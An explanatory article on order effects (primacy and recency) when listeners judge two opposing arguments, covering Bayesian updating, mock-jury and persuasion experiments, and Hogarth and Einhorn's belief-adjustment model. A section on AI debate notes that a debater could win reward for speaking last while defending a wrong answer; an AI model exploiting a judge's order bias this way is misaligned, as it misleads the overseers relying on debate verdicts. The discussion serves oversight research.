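# Primacy and recency effects when people judge opposing arguments in turn

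## What counts as an order effect when two sides argue in turn?

An order effect is a difference in judgment caused only by the order in which people meet the same material. Psychologists have studied such effects since the mid-twentieth century, mostly with persuasive speeches and mock trials. The question comes up wherever two sides argue in turn before someone who must choose between them, whether in court, in a debating competition or in a debate between two AI systems. Smith's encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects* describes studies in which the first speaker had more influence, studies in which the last speaker did, and studies that found no difference.

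*Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from earlier research. People imagined that they were jurors in a criminal case with a strong prosecution and a weak defence, and rated the probability of guilt. The rating was 0.72 when the prosecution came first and 0.75 when it came second. This is a small *recency effect*, meaning that the material heard last had more influence. If the rating had been higher when the prosecution came first, it would have been a *primacy effect*, meaning that the material heard first had more influence.

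The *order gap* is the change in support for a side (its win rate, its votes or its rated probability) when that side moves from speaking first to speaking last. For the prosecution above, it is 0.75 − 0.72 = +0.03, or 3 percentage points. A positive gap means recency and a negative one means primacy. The gap is the same for both sides. Support for the defence is 0.25 when it speaks first and 0.28 when it speaks last, so its gap is also +0.03.

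An order effect can occur even when nobody is arguing. Trueblood and Busemeyer (2012), in *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning*, describe an experiment in which 315 physicians estimated how likely it was that a woman had an infection. Their initial estimate was 0.67. Some then read her history and physical exam findings, which raised the estimate to 0.78, followed by her laboratory results, which lowered it to 0.51. Others read the laboratory results first, which lowered the estimate to 0.44, and then the history and exam findings, which raised it to 0.59. The final estimate was therefore 0.08 higher when the history and exam findings came last. Each body of evidence also moved the estimate further when it came second. The history and exam findings, for example, added 0.11 when read first and 0.15 when read last.

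### Why order makes no difference under Bayes' rule

Most researchers who call an order effect a mistake have Bayes' rule in mind, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, writes it in terms of odds. The odds of guilt after a piece of evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*: the probability of seeing that evidence if the defendant is guilty, divided by the probability of seeing it if the defendant is innocent. For two independent pieces of evidence, with ratios $L_1$ and $L_2$,

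$$\text{final odds} = L_2 \times L_1 \times \text{starting odds}.$$

Suppose a judge starts at even odds of guilt, 1 to 1. The prosecution's evidence is four times as probable if the defendant is guilty as if innocent, so it multiplies the odds by 4. The defence's evidence is half as probable if the defendant is guilty, so it multiplies the odds by 1/2. With the prosecution first, the odds go from 1 to 4 and then to 2. With the defence first, they go from 1 to 1/2 and then to 2. Either way, the judge ends at odds of 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67. The order would affect the judge's final belief only if the judge stopped listening after the first side, when the probability of guilt is 0.80 with the prosecution first and 0.33 with the defence first.

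Two pieces of evidence have the same total weight in either order, even if they are not independent, because the probability of hearing both A and B is the same as the probability of hearing both B and A. If two witnesses have compared notes, for example, whichever testifies second adds less than they would have alone, so the order affects each witness's share of the total.

A small departure from the rule is enough to break this. Benjamin describes people's errors with a model from the economist David Grether, in which a person raises the likelihood ratio to a power $c$ and the earlier odds to a power $d$. Bayes' rule is the case where both equal 1. A person who starts at even odds and updates after each of two items ends at

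$$\text{final odds} = L_2^{\,c} \times L_1^{\,cd}.$$

The first item carries an extra $d$ because it is already part of the earlier belief when the second arrives. If people give too little weight to what they already believed, $d$ is below 1 and the result is recency. Pooling experiments in which people saw signals one at a time, Benjamin estimates $c$ at about 0.53 and $d$ at about 0.88. With those values and the invented ratios above, the probability of guilt is 0.57 when the prosecution goes first and 0.60 when it goes last. This 3-point gap is close to the mock jurors' gap by coincidence, since it depends on the numbers chosen, but it shows that a judge need not be wildly irrational to produce a gap of that size.

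Other departures produce primacy. People may read new evidence as support for whatever they already think, which favours the side that argued first. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) gives a more formal account of primacy, in which a person who cannot settle on one starting belief holds several and drops those that fit the first evidence poorly. Later evidence then acts only on the remaining beliefs. The best-known psychological account of both primacy and recency is Hogarth and Einhorn's 1992 belief-adjustment model, in which a person adjusts their current belief with each new item of evidence.

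### When order may rightly matter

All of this assumes that the evidence is the same in both orders. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) limits the result to cases where neither item revises the other or makes it obsolete. A reply is often meant to do that. If the defence speaks second and shows that the prosecution's main witness was abroad on the night in question, that speech would make no sense first, so a defence that spoke first would have to give a different one.

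Order can also matter when evidence is uncertain. After hearing one witness describe a traffic light, a juror might be 80 percent sure that it was red, then discard that figure and settle on 30 percent after hearing a second. In the reverse order, the juror would end at 80. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) traces this behaviour to Jeffrey's rule, in which a person assigns the uncertain fact a new probability directly and adjusts other beliefs to match, so a second assignment can overwrite the first. If the juror instead treats each witness's testimony as a likelihood ratio, the order no longer affects the result.

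The timing of a speech can also be informative in itself. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, consider a juror who hears a prosecutor call a single witness with circumstantial evidence. The juror may come away *less* convinced of guilt, on the reasoning that a prosecutor with anything better would have used it. It seems fair to extend this to order. A feeble defence that comes after a strong prosecution had its chance to answer and did not take it, whereas the same feeble defence given first had nothing yet to answer. A careful juror could hold the silence against the defence only in the former case. (This would make guilt look likelier with the prosecution first, so it cannot explain the 0.72 and 0.75 above, which run the other way.)

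In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2000) asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine a debate about whether education was improving in the world's capitals. An opponent has just shown that it got worse in Bangkok, and there is time to mention only one city where it got better: Mexico City, Manila, Cairo or Brussels. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no other city drew more than 21 percent. When Amsterdam replaced Bangkok, 78 percent of another 62 students chose Brussels. Geography has no bearing on the question, yet the students felt that a good reply should name a city close to the opponent's.

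Glazer and Rubinstein used a small model to argue that it may not be a fallacy for a verdict to depend on the order of the arguments. In the model, five facts bear on a decision, each favours one side, and the listener wants to pick the side with the majority. The debaters know all five facts and cannot lie, but there is time for only two arguments. The listener can choose the rules in advance, including which replies will count as good enough. If one debater gives both arguments, the best rule still leads to the wrong decision in 4 of the 32 possible situations. If the two debaters speak at once, the best rule does so in the equivalent of 5. Every optimal procedure has them speak in sequence. Under such a procedure, two opposing arguments can each win when made first and lose when made in reply, so reversing their order reverses the verdict. The listener is right to allow this, because a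 debater's choice of reply shows something about which replies were not available.

Treating the order as one more piece of evidence could be used to excuse every order effect. Wojciechowski and colleagues object that this explains too much, since it gives no guidance on whether to expect recency, primacy or no effect. And when an experiment fixes the texts and chooses at random which comes first, the order carries no information about the case, so judgments that differ by order are hard to defend.

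### Memory, weight and the last word

People who ask whether it is better to go first or last often confuse how well an argument is remembered with how well it persuades. People who have read a list tend to recall its beginning and end better than its middle, which psychologists call the *serial-position effect*. The glossary entry *Serial position effect* distinguishes this from order effects in general. A juror may recall the closing speech almost word for word and still side with the opening one. The Bonn Institute, a German journalism institute, describes similar mismatches between people's overall impression of a person or event and the details they can recall. Smith likewise reports that memory on its own did not predict persuasion well. Memory may still play some part. Wojciechowski and colleagues mention a mock-trial study in which incriminating evidence led to more guilty verdicts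 when it came late, and they call jurors' memory of that evidence a plausible but perhaps partial explanation.

Primacy and recency here refer to how much weight a listener gives an early or late argument in the final judgment, regardless of what the listener remembers.

The *last-mover advantage* is different again, because it comes from making the final speech, which the opponent cannot answer. The last speaker can make a claim that the opponent could have refuted with one good question. This advantage does not require any bias in the listener. Even a judge with perfect recall who weighed every argument equally might accept such a claim, because the judge never heard the rebuttal.

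The mock jurors above heard whole cases, one side and then the other. How a speaker orders the arguments within a case is a separate problem. Chen and Olszewski develop a theory of this choice in *Effective Persuasion*. Under certain assumptions about what debaters gain from the audience's belief, including a form of loss aversion, the opening speaker should start with weaker arguments, and the second speaker should answer weak arguments with weak ones and strong arguments with strong ones. The theory does not establish which side benefits from going first.

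Some procedures let one side speak both first and last. According to Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons*, Lawson wrote about this in 1968, referring to criminal trials where the prosecution makes the first opening statement and also speaks last in closing. The prosecution might then benefit from primacy, recency and having the last word all at once, so we couldn't tell from its success which of them was responsible.

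### Why the order has to be swapped

If one side always speaks first in a study and wins 60 percent of the votes, perhaps it had the better case and speaking order had no effect, or perhaps the cases were equal and going first added ten percentage points. That result can't distinguish the two explanations, however many judges take part. To separate them, researchers use *counterbalancing*, which means presenting the same case to different judges in both orders. The average of the side's two vote shares then reflects the merits of its case, and the difference between them is the order gap.

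Wojciechowski and colleagues used summaries of six real criminal cases from Poland, each with an incriminating half and an exonerating half. For each case, some participants read the incriminating half first and others read the exonerating half first. They rated guilt on a ten-point scale, which the researchers converted to a 0–1 scale. Ratings were higher when the incriminating half came last, by 0.21 for 40 lay people, 0.14 for 40 judges, 0.12 for 18 prosecutors and 0.08 for 22 attorneys. The differences between these groups were not statistically significant, so the figures do not show that legal training protects against the effect. The participants read their booklets at home and could have read the halves out of order, but psychology students also showed recency with the same cases in a supervised follow-up.

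Benjamin points out that early and late evidence can both outweigh what comes in the middle, and that the usual comparison of two orders, even in a well-balanced study, shows only which effect is stronger. If both orders give the same result, it could mean that order has no influence, or that primacy and recency cancelled out.

### Order in AI debate

*AI debate* is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposed answers and a human or AI judge picks one. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, in the hope that a judge who could not find the right answer alone could still recognise it after each debater had attacked the other's case. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes its two main forms. In a *simultaneous debate*, both debaters write their speeches for a round having seen only the earlier rounds. In a *sequential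 debate*, the second debater reads the first one's speech before replying in the same round, and so also gets a final word that nobody answers. Developers could use the judge's verdicts as a training signal, rewarding the winning debater so that it learns to argue in ways that win. The proposal therefore depends on judges choosing the true answer. If they lean towards whoever speaks last, training will partly reward speaking last, and a debater can earn that reward while defending a wrong answer.

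What researchers can measure by swapping the order of speeches depends on the form of the debate. In a simultaneous debate, neither speech in a round depends on the other, so a researcher can show the judge the same words in either order. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses this design. In a sequential debate, the second speech answers the first, so swapping them produces nonsense, as Carro and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. Researchers can still hold a new debate with the speaking order reversed, so that each answer is defended second once. But the speeches will differ, and any gap between the results will combine the weight the judge gives to late material with any advantage the second debater gained from being able to reply.

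## What happened when listeners heard two opposed speeches one after the other?

Research on this question began in 1925, when F. H. Lund proposed a "law of primacy in persuasion" after observing that the arguments people met first influenced their final position more than the arguments they met later. Cromwell's *The relative effect on audience attitude of the first versus the second argumentative speech* (1950) contradicted this, reporting that the second speech had the greater effect.

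Carl Hovland and colleagues at Yale, who had studied persuasion since the Second World War, took up the disagreement in *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion* (1957). Their results were also mixed, so they looked for the conditions that favour one effect or the other. One condition was how much the listener cares. Krugman (1965) quotes Hovland's conclusion that order has more influence on people with "relatively weak desires for understanding" than on people who like to think things through. Hovland also found that both primacy and recency were stronger when people had little personal stake in the topic, but this does not show which of the two will occur.

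Another condition was whether people committed themselves to a view after hearing only one side, as the Yale group noted they often do. One would expect this to help the first speaker, since a juror who has told a friend over lunch that the defendant is obviously guilty would have to back down to side with the defence that afternoon.

### A trial with a week's delay

In 1959 Norman Miller and Donald Campbell tested whether the timing of the speeches could explain the conflicting results. They edited the court transcripts of a suit for damages over a defective vaporizer, putting all the material for the plaintiff in one long block and all the material for the other side in another. Some people heard the plaintiff's block first and others heard it second. Miller and Campbell also varied the delay between the two blocks and the delay between the second block and the judgment. Each delay was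 either zero or one week, which gave four combinations.

| Time between the two cases | Time before the judgment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | No order effect |
| None | One week | Primacy |
| One week | None | Recency |
| One week | One week | No order effect |

The explanation assumes that persuasion works much like memory. People forget much of a case in the first week after hearing it, and much less in the second week. If they hear the two cases a week apart and judge right after the second, the second is fresh and the first has faded. If they hear both cases in a row and judge a week later, both have faded about equally, and the second has lost its advantage.

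Forgetting alone cannot produce primacy, however, because the case heard last is always at least as fresh as the other one. The account therefore needs another assumption. As Smith describes it in *Primacy/Recency Effects*, the first message interferes with how people process the second. A simple formula shows how the two assumptions combine. Let $R(t)$ be the share of a case's force that remains after time $t$, let $g$ be the time between hearing the first case and hearing the second, let $d$ be the delay before the judgment, and let $p$ be the lasting handicap of coming second. Then

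$$\text{advantage of the side heard last} = R(d) - R(d+g) - p.$$

Suppose that a case keeps 90 percent of its force after the time it takes to hear the other side, 50 percent after a week and 40 percent after two weeks, and that the handicap is 0.1. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the whole pattern:

- With no delays, the advantage is 1 − 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.
- With a week before the judgment only, it is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.1, which is primacy. (After a week, an extra hour of forgetting makes almost no difference.)
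- With a week between the cases only, it is 1 − 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.4, which is recency.
- With a week in both places, it is 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.

*Primacy and Recency Effects*, a chapter in an open LibreTexts textbook, uses the results to advise speakers to go first if the opponent will follow immediately and the decision will come later, and to go last if there will be a long break between the speeches and the decision will come right after the second. Many debates fit neither case, because the speeches follow one another directly and the judge decides at once. Miller and Campbell found no order effect with that timing.

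Later tests support the forgetting part of the account better than the primacy part. Insko (1964) and Wilson and Miller (1968) varied the delays again and found that the advantage of the side heard last weakens as more time passes before the judgment. In *Attitude Change in Relation to the Primacy-Recency Problem and Retention-Acceptance Factors* (1970), Johnson had students read statements for and against a university's pass-fail grading system, one set after the other, and give their opinion either immediately or a week later. Johnson expected recency in the immediate judgments and primacy in the delayed ones, but found neither. The immediate result matches Miller and Campbell's, but the delayed one does not. Perhaps a few printed statements interfere less with one another than two long blocks of trial testimony do.

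Johnson also tested whether memory was responsible. If people favour the side they remember better, what they recall should predict what they think. But recall correlated only 0.09 with students' final attitudes, so it accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in them (the correlation squared). Acceptance of the statements correlated 0.46 and accounted for about 21 percent, which is not very surprising, since accepting the arguments for pass-fail grading is close to being in favour of it. The weak correlation for recall is more of a problem for the forgetting account.

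The vaporizer trial gives mixed evidence on the same point. LibreTexts reports that when a week separated the two cases, people remembered much more about the side they had heard last, and suggests that this explains the recency effect. But Johnson says Miller and Campbell found that how much people remembered did not account for the change in attitudes. Time could still weaken an argument's influence in a way that a recall test misses. For example, someone might remember that the vaporizer had a faulty lid but no longer feel that it matters much.

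### Political messages weeks apart

Election campaigns often resemble the arrangement in which Miller and Campbell found a recency effect, because voters may hear one side's message days or weeks before the other's. Political scientists study these messages as *frames*, ways of presenting an issue that stress one consideration over others. For example, one side might frame a planned rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a matter of public safety.

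In 2010 Dennis Chong and James Druckman reported experiments on competing frames that reached people at different times. They concluded that people typically give more weight to the most recent message because earlier arguments tend to become less accessible over time. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) note that several other experiments, and observational studies of real campaigns, support the same pattern, which they summarise as "all else constant, recency effects prevail". In another news-framing experiment, with 1,324 participants, the latest of several competing frames affected opinion most.

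This evidence supports recency after a gap better than one edited trial could, because it comes from different topics and research groups. But it applies to messages that arrive separately, which Chong and Druckman explicitly contrast with messages that people receive together. In everyday life, people persuaded by the first message may also look for similar messages before the second one arrives, which would help the side that spoke first.

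Chong and Druckman also found that the result depends on how people process information. In a follow-up, *Counter-Framing Effects*, people who were motivated to form a strong opinion when they met the first frame tended to defend that opinion against a later reply, at least under some conditions. A campaign that waits to answer its opponent may therefore do well with inattentive voters but badly with attentive ones.

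### How much the listener thinks

Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994), in *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, proposed that differences in how hard people thought about the messages could account for much of the earlier disagreement between studies. In two experiments, they varied the order of two opposing messages and how relevant the topic was to participants. The first message had more influence on the final judgment when conditions encouraged people to think hard about the messages, and the second had more influence when conditions encouraged little thought.

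Suppose a university is considering a new final exam. On this account, a student who would have to take it will probably think carefully about the first message, form a firm opinion, and have reasons ready when the opposing message arrives, which produces a primacy effect. A student who will graduate before the exam begins may skim both messages, form no firm opinion, and go along with the one they heard last, which produces a recency effect.

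Distraction should then have the same effect as lack of interest, because it also prevents people from thinking. It did in three consumer experiments in *Making judgments in a two-sequence cue environment*, where people judged a product's quality from a strong cue and a weak one. Undistracted people rated the product more highly when the strong cue came first. Distraction reversed the effect, so that the later cue had more influence. The cues differed in strength and did not come from opponents, so the experiments are better evidence for the general mechanism than for any prediction about debates.

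More thought can lead to either primacy or recency, depending on how the arguments are presented. In two other experiments, participants read arguments for and against a hypothetical exam policy. Some saw the arguments in two labelled groups, one for and one against, while others saw them without this grouping. One experiment compared people by how relevant the policy was to them, and the other by how much they enjoy thinking. In both, when the arguments were grouped, people with more motivation to think were more prone to primacy than people with less, but they were more prone to recency when the arguments were not grouped.

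Perhaps careful readers can form an opinion before the other side begins if they meet all the arguments on one side together, but have no definite opinion to defend if the arguments are mixed. Two uninterrupted speeches group the arguments about as clearly as possible, so an attentive audience should lean towards the first speaker. That prediction is much less secure if the speakers alternate in short turns.

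It is also uncertain how large the effect would be in an audience that cares about getting the answer right. Haugtvedt and Wegener found primacy when people thought hard, but Hovland thought order mattered less to people with a strong desire to understand. Smith describes findings closer to Hovland's view. In work by Philip Tetlock and colleagues on impressions of other people, both primacy and recency tended to diminish when people were personally responsible for a decision or thought the outcome was important.

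These findings could be consistent if people think hard in different ways. A person with a stake in the outcome may decide early and spend the second speech looking for flaws, while someone who will have to justify the decision may wait until both sides have finished. The judge of a formal debate is usually supposed to wait. If judges do, the primacy effect in Haugtvedt and Wegener's experiments may not predict their verdicts well.

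### Where listeners expect the important points

Eric Igou and Herbert Bless looked at what people assume about the speaker, whereas the forgetting and amount-of-thought accounts explain order effects by what goes on in one person's mind. In three studies reported in *Inferring the importance of arguments* (2003), they found that people expect the most important arguments at a particular point in a message, and that arguments had the most influence there. Someone who says "the flat is small, but it's close to work" is probably recommending it, while someone who says "the flat is close to work, but it's small" probably isn't. A listener who gives more weight to the second half of each sentence has understood the speaker correctly.

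If this explanation is right, the effect should disappear when people have no reason to think the order means anything. The three studies found this, and so did a later experiment, *Conversational expectations as a basis for order effects in persuasion* (2007). An order effect occurred when the usual expectation applied, but no reliable effect remained when the researchers discredited that expectation. An argument's position also changed how important people thought the argument was, and this accounted for the position's effect on their attitudes.

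In one of the 2003 studies, participants received one argument for a position and one against it, either from a single communicator or from two. Igou, in a comment on *Judgments and decisions based on attempts to disambiguate the given information*, reports that a recency effect appeared only when the same communicator gave both arguments. This would make sense if listeners were using the order to work out what the communicator thought. When two people each argue one side, as in a debate, the order depends on whose turn it is and doesn't indicate which argument is stronger.

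Experiments in which one author presents both sides may therefore show recency that would not occur between rival speakers. Readers who see a study of "two-sided messages" cited as evidence about debates may want to check whether it used rival speakers, since the phrase usually refers to a single text that mentions the opposing view.

### Asking for an opinion between the two sides

*Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) reports three experiments of this kind with 1,124 participants, who all initially believed that homeopathy works better than a placebo. Most then read two short texts. One described individual studies that had found evidence for homeopathy. The other explained the scientific consensus that, on the evidence as a whole, it works no better than a placebo. At the end, participants said whether they thought homeopathy works, thought it doesn't,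 or had no idea.

After each text in the first two experiments, every reader rated how trustworthy research on homeopathy is. In the third, only some readers did. The order gap below is the change in the probability of saying that homeopathy does not work when the consensus came last instead of first.

| Experiment | Participants in the experiment | Trust rating between the texts | Order gap |
|---|---|---|---|
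| 1 | 286 | Yes | +16 points |
| 2 | 322 | Yes | +15 points |
| 3 | 516 | Yes | +18 points |
| 3 | 516 | No | −3 points |

(The participant numbers include comparison groups that read only the consensus or neither text.)

All three experiments found a recency effect of similar size when people gave the rating, but there was no significant order effect when they did not. The +18 is the most convincing result because the researchers had registered their prediction for it in advance. They had not planned to compare people who gave the rating with people who did not, but the difference was statistically significant and fits their explanation.

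That explanation is that people want to be consistent. In the first experiment, people who had just read about the favourable studies rated the trustworthiness of homeopathy research at 5.35 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.81 among those who had just read about the consensus. Having called the research trustworthy, they would have found it awkward to dismiss the same field when it turned out to contradict their belief. Those who went on to give up their belief tended to keep their trust rating steady, while those who kept the belief tended to lower their rating. People who read the consensus first could call the research untrustworthy straight away without contradicting an earlier rating.

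Here an early commitment helped the text that came last, whereas the juror who announces a verdict at lunchtime helps the side that spoke first. The effects differ because the juror has committed to a side, while the homeopathy supporters had vouched for a source that was about to disagree with them.

Another possible explanation for the results is that a question between the two texts leads people to update their opinion step by step, which favours recency in Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model. The third experiment cannot separate this from the wish to be consistent, because removing the rating removed both possible causes. An experiment that asked an unrelated question between the texts, or asked only for a current belief, would help distinguish the two explanations.

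Other recent studies of two-sided messages differ on which order works best, even without such a rating. Wang and Huang (2024) found that a message about in-person classes during the pandemic changed more minds when it affirmed readers' existing beliefs before challenging them. Xu and Petty (2024) found the opposite order more effective in messages on topics such as face masks. But they measured how open people said they were to the other side, not whether people changed their minds. Their affirming-first message also opened with a statement that it would explain why masks are important, so readers already knew what it would argue.

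The homeopathy experiments tested the order of two texts within one message, without rival speakers. The trust rating worked as it did because both texts drew on the same body of research, so trust in the first carried over to the second. Two debaters do not share a reputation in this way. If a judge rates the first debater as trustworthy halfway through, wanting to be consistent would not lead the judge to believe the opponent, and may well lead the judge to doubt them.

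## How does the belief-adjustment model predict which speaker gains?

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn developed the belief-adjustment model to explain why experiments on order had produced conflicting results. In the model, each adjusted belief becomes the starting point for judging the next item of evidence. Psychologists call this *anchoring and adjustment*, and the current belief is the anchor. Which speaker gains depends on how far each speech moves the belief and on whether the listener adjusts after each speech or only once, after hearing both.

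### The equation

For a person who adjusts after every item, the new belief is

$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w_k\,[\,s(x_k) - R\,].$$

- $S_k$ is the person's belief in a claim after item number $k$, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). $S_{k-1}$ is the belief just before that item, and $S_0$ is the belief before any evidence.
- $x_k$ is the item itself, and $s(x_k)$ is its strength in this person's eyes.
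- $R$ is the reference point with which the person compares the item.
- $w_k$ is the adjustment weight, from 0 to 1, which sets how far the comparison moves the belief.

The reference point $R$ depends on how the person encodes the evidence. In *evaluation*, the person asks whether the item counts for or against the claim. Strength runs from −1 to +1 and $R$ is 0, so anything in the claim's favour raises the belief. In *estimation*, the person treats the item as pointing to a position on the scale and compares it with the current belief, so $R = S_{k-1}$. If a juror who is 80 percent sure of guilt hears testimony that alone would suggest 60 percent, the juror becomes surer in evaluation, because the testimony is incriminating, but less sure in estimation, because 60 is below 80.

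People sometimes use estimation where it causes errors. Lopes (1981), in *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes*, showed students two samples of ten parts from a milling machine and asked whether the machine was cutting parts too large or too small. About 75 percent of parts were large if the machine was cutting too large, and about 25 percent if it was cutting too small. Suppose that nine parts in the first sample are large and seven in the second. The second sample is weaker evidence, but under Bayes' rule it should still multiply the odds of "too large" by 81. Lopes predicted that students would instead become less confident after the weaker sample, and the experiments found such errors. Similarly, a debater who follows an excellent argument with a mediocre one could leave a judge who thinks this way less convinced.

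Evaluation seems the more natural choice for judging whether a claim is true or a defendant is guilty, and the two-speech example below uses it.

### Why strong beliefs fall further

Hogarth and Einhorn assumed that the weight depends on what the person already believes:

$$w_k = \alpha S_{k-1} \ \text{ for evidence against}, \qquad w_k = \beta\,(1 - S_{k-1}) \ \text{ for evidence in favour}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the person's sensitivity to negative evidence and $\beta$ is their sensitivity to positive evidence, each between 0 and 1. The model assumes a *contrast effect*. The same disconfirming information has more impact when the anchor is larger (Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*), and positive information raises a strong belief less than a weak one (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993, *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*).

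The assumption is quite extreme for beliefs near certainty. A person with $\alpha = 0.5$ who hears evidence of strength −0.6 loses 30 percent of whatever belief they hold, so a belief of 0.5 falls to 0.35 and a belief of 0.99 falls to 0.69. Under Bayes' rule, evidence that lowered a belief from 0.5 to 0.35 would lower a belief of 0.99 only to 0.98.

In evaluation, the order effect comes entirely from this assumption. If both speeches had the same fixed weight, the listener would add one adjustment, subtract the other, and reach the same final belief in either order.

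### Two speeches worked through

Suppose a listener's belief in a claim starts at 0.5, with $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$. One speaker argues for the claim with strength +0.6, and the other argues against it with strength −0.6.

| | For, then against | Against, then for |
|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight of the first speech | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Belief after the first speech | 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.65 | 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.35 |
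| Weight of the second speech | 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.325 | 0.5 × (1 − 0.35) = 0.325 |
| Belief after the second speech | 0.65 − 0.325 × 0.6 = 0.455 | 0.35 + 0.325 × 0.6 = 0.545 |

The speeches are equally strong, but the last speaker has the advantage. The order gap is 0.545 − 0.455 = +0.09, a recency effect of 9 percentage points.

A short proof gives the gap for any pair of opposing speeches. Let $a$ be $\beta$ times the strength of the speech in favour, and let $b$ be $\alpha$ times the strength of the speech against, ignoring its minus sign. In the example, both are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The speech in favour changes a belief $S$ to $S + a(1-S)$, and the speech against changes it to $S - bS$. Applying them in each order gives

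$$\text{for, then against:}\quad S + a(1-S) - bS - ab(1-S)$$

$$\text{against, then for:}\quad S - bS + a(1-S) + abS$$

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves $abS + ab(1-S)$, which is $ab$. The starting belief has dropped out.

Each term in that sum comes from one speaking order. When the opponent of the claim speaks last, the speech removes $ab(1-S)$ of the belief that the supporter has just added. When the supporter speaks last, the opponent has already lowered the belief, so the supporter has more room to raise it and adds an extra $abS$.

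Since $a$ and $b$ cannot be negative, a listener with constant sensitivity who evaluates the speeches one at a time can never show primacy. The gap is small if either side has a poor case. With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.05$, it is only 3 points. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports a related experimental result, that recency was larger when the opposing items were further apart in value.

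The physicians who judged how likely a woman was to have an infection gave an estimate at each stage, so their averages can roughly illustrate the model. The history and exam findings raised the estimate from 0.67 to 0.78, a third of the way to certainty, so $a$ is about 0.33. The laboratory results, when they came first, lowered it from 0.67 to 0.44, so $b$ is about 0.34. The formula then gives a gap of 0.11, while the actual gap was 0.08.

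The order of speakers can shift a judge's belief without changing the verdict. With the values in the table, a judge who starts at 0.9 ends at 0.65 if the claim's opponent speaks last and at 0.74 if its supporter does, and so sides with the claim either way. Only judges who start between about 0.41 and 0.59 would change their verdict if the order were reversed. The same 9-point gap in belief could therefore change many votes in an evenly split case and none in a lopsided one.

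### Speeches with several arguments

A speech usually contains more than one argument, but the proof still holds if each side speaks in one uninterrupted block. Suppose the supporter makes five arguments, and each closes 10 percent of the listener's remaining distance to certainty. After all five, 0.9⁵ = 0.59 of the distance remains, so the whole speech closes 41 percent of it and can be treated as a single argument with $a = 0.41$. Against an equally good opponent, the gap would be 0.41 × 0.41, or about 17 points.

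The order of the five arguments does not change the listener's final belief, because multiplying the remaining shares gives the same result in any order. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) describes this as the model's prediction when the evidence is all positive or all negative. On this account, a speaker who faces no opponent would gain nothing from saving the best argument for the end.

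### How a single judgment can favour the first speaker

The calculations so far assume *step-by-step* processing, in which the listener revises the belief after each item. In *end-of-sequence* processing, the listener combines the evidence first and adjusts once:

$$S_k = S_0 + w_k\,[\,s(x_1, \ldots, x_k) - R\,].$$

The term $s(x_1, \ldots, x_k)$ is the combined strength of all the items. If a listener combines speeches of +0.6 and −0.6 with equal weight, the total is 0 and the belief stays at 0.5 in either order. Almilia, Hartono and colleagues (2013) say in *Examining the Effects of Presentation Patterns, Orders, and Information Types* that a single judgment can reduce recency because positive and negative evidence cancel in this way.

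Hogarth and Einhorn explain primacy through the anchor, the belief from which a listener adjusts. A listener with no firm opinion beforehand may take the first item as the anchor and adjust once for the rest. Suppose the speech in favour supports a belief of 0.8, the speech against supports 0.2, and the listener moves 40 percent of the way from the first to the second. With the speech in favour first, the belief starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.56. With the speech against first, it starts at 0.2 and rises to 0.44. The gap is 0.44 − 0.56 = −0.12, which is primacy. A listener who moved more than halfway would show recency, so this explanation depends on people moving less than halfway.

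The *response mode* is step-by-step if people give a judgment after every item and end-of-sequence if they give only one, after all the items. The response mode does not determine how people form their judgments. A juror who votes only once, for example, can still revise a private opinion after every witness. Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to do this when the material is too complex to hold in mind and combine at the end. Even a single final judgment should then show recency.

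People may also process arguments in aggregate instead of updating their belief after each one. The step-by-step equation assumes that the current belief sums up everything the person has heard. Sarnoff tested that assumption in an economic experiment and found that it did not always hold, because participants processed signals in aggregate.

### Predictions for mixed evidence

The model's predictions for evidence on both sides depend on the response mode, the complexity of the material and the number of items. Almilia and colleagues set the limit for a short series at 12 items, and relate complexity to the familiarity of the task and the length of each item.

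| Material | Judgment after every item | One judgment at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Recency, because each item adjusts the latest belief and opposing evidence moves a strong belief further | Primacy, because the first item serves as the anchor and people combine the others into one adjustment |
| Short and complex | Recency, for the same reason | Recency, because people cannot easily combine complex items and so revise as they go |
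| Long and simple | A pull towards primacy, because people become less sensitive to new items as the series goes on | A pull towards primacy, because people cannot hold so many items in mind, revise as they go, and become less sensitive |
| Long and complex | A pull towards primacy, because sensitivity falls in the same way | A pull towards primacy, because people revise as they go and become less sensitive |

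"A pull towards primacy" is weaker than a prediction of primacy. Falling sensitivity works against the contrast effect, and either may win.

A debate with one speech on each side seems to belong in the second row, because it has two items and both are complex. The model's clearest prediction is that the last speaker in such a debate gains, whether the judge reports an opinion after each speech or only at the end.

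The predicted advantage for the last speaker depends on counting each speech as one item. If each side makes seven arguments and the judge weighs them separately, there are 14 items, which is no longer a short series, and the advantage would shrink or reverse. The model has no rule for where one item ends and the next begins, so two researchers could derive different predictions from the same pair of speeches.

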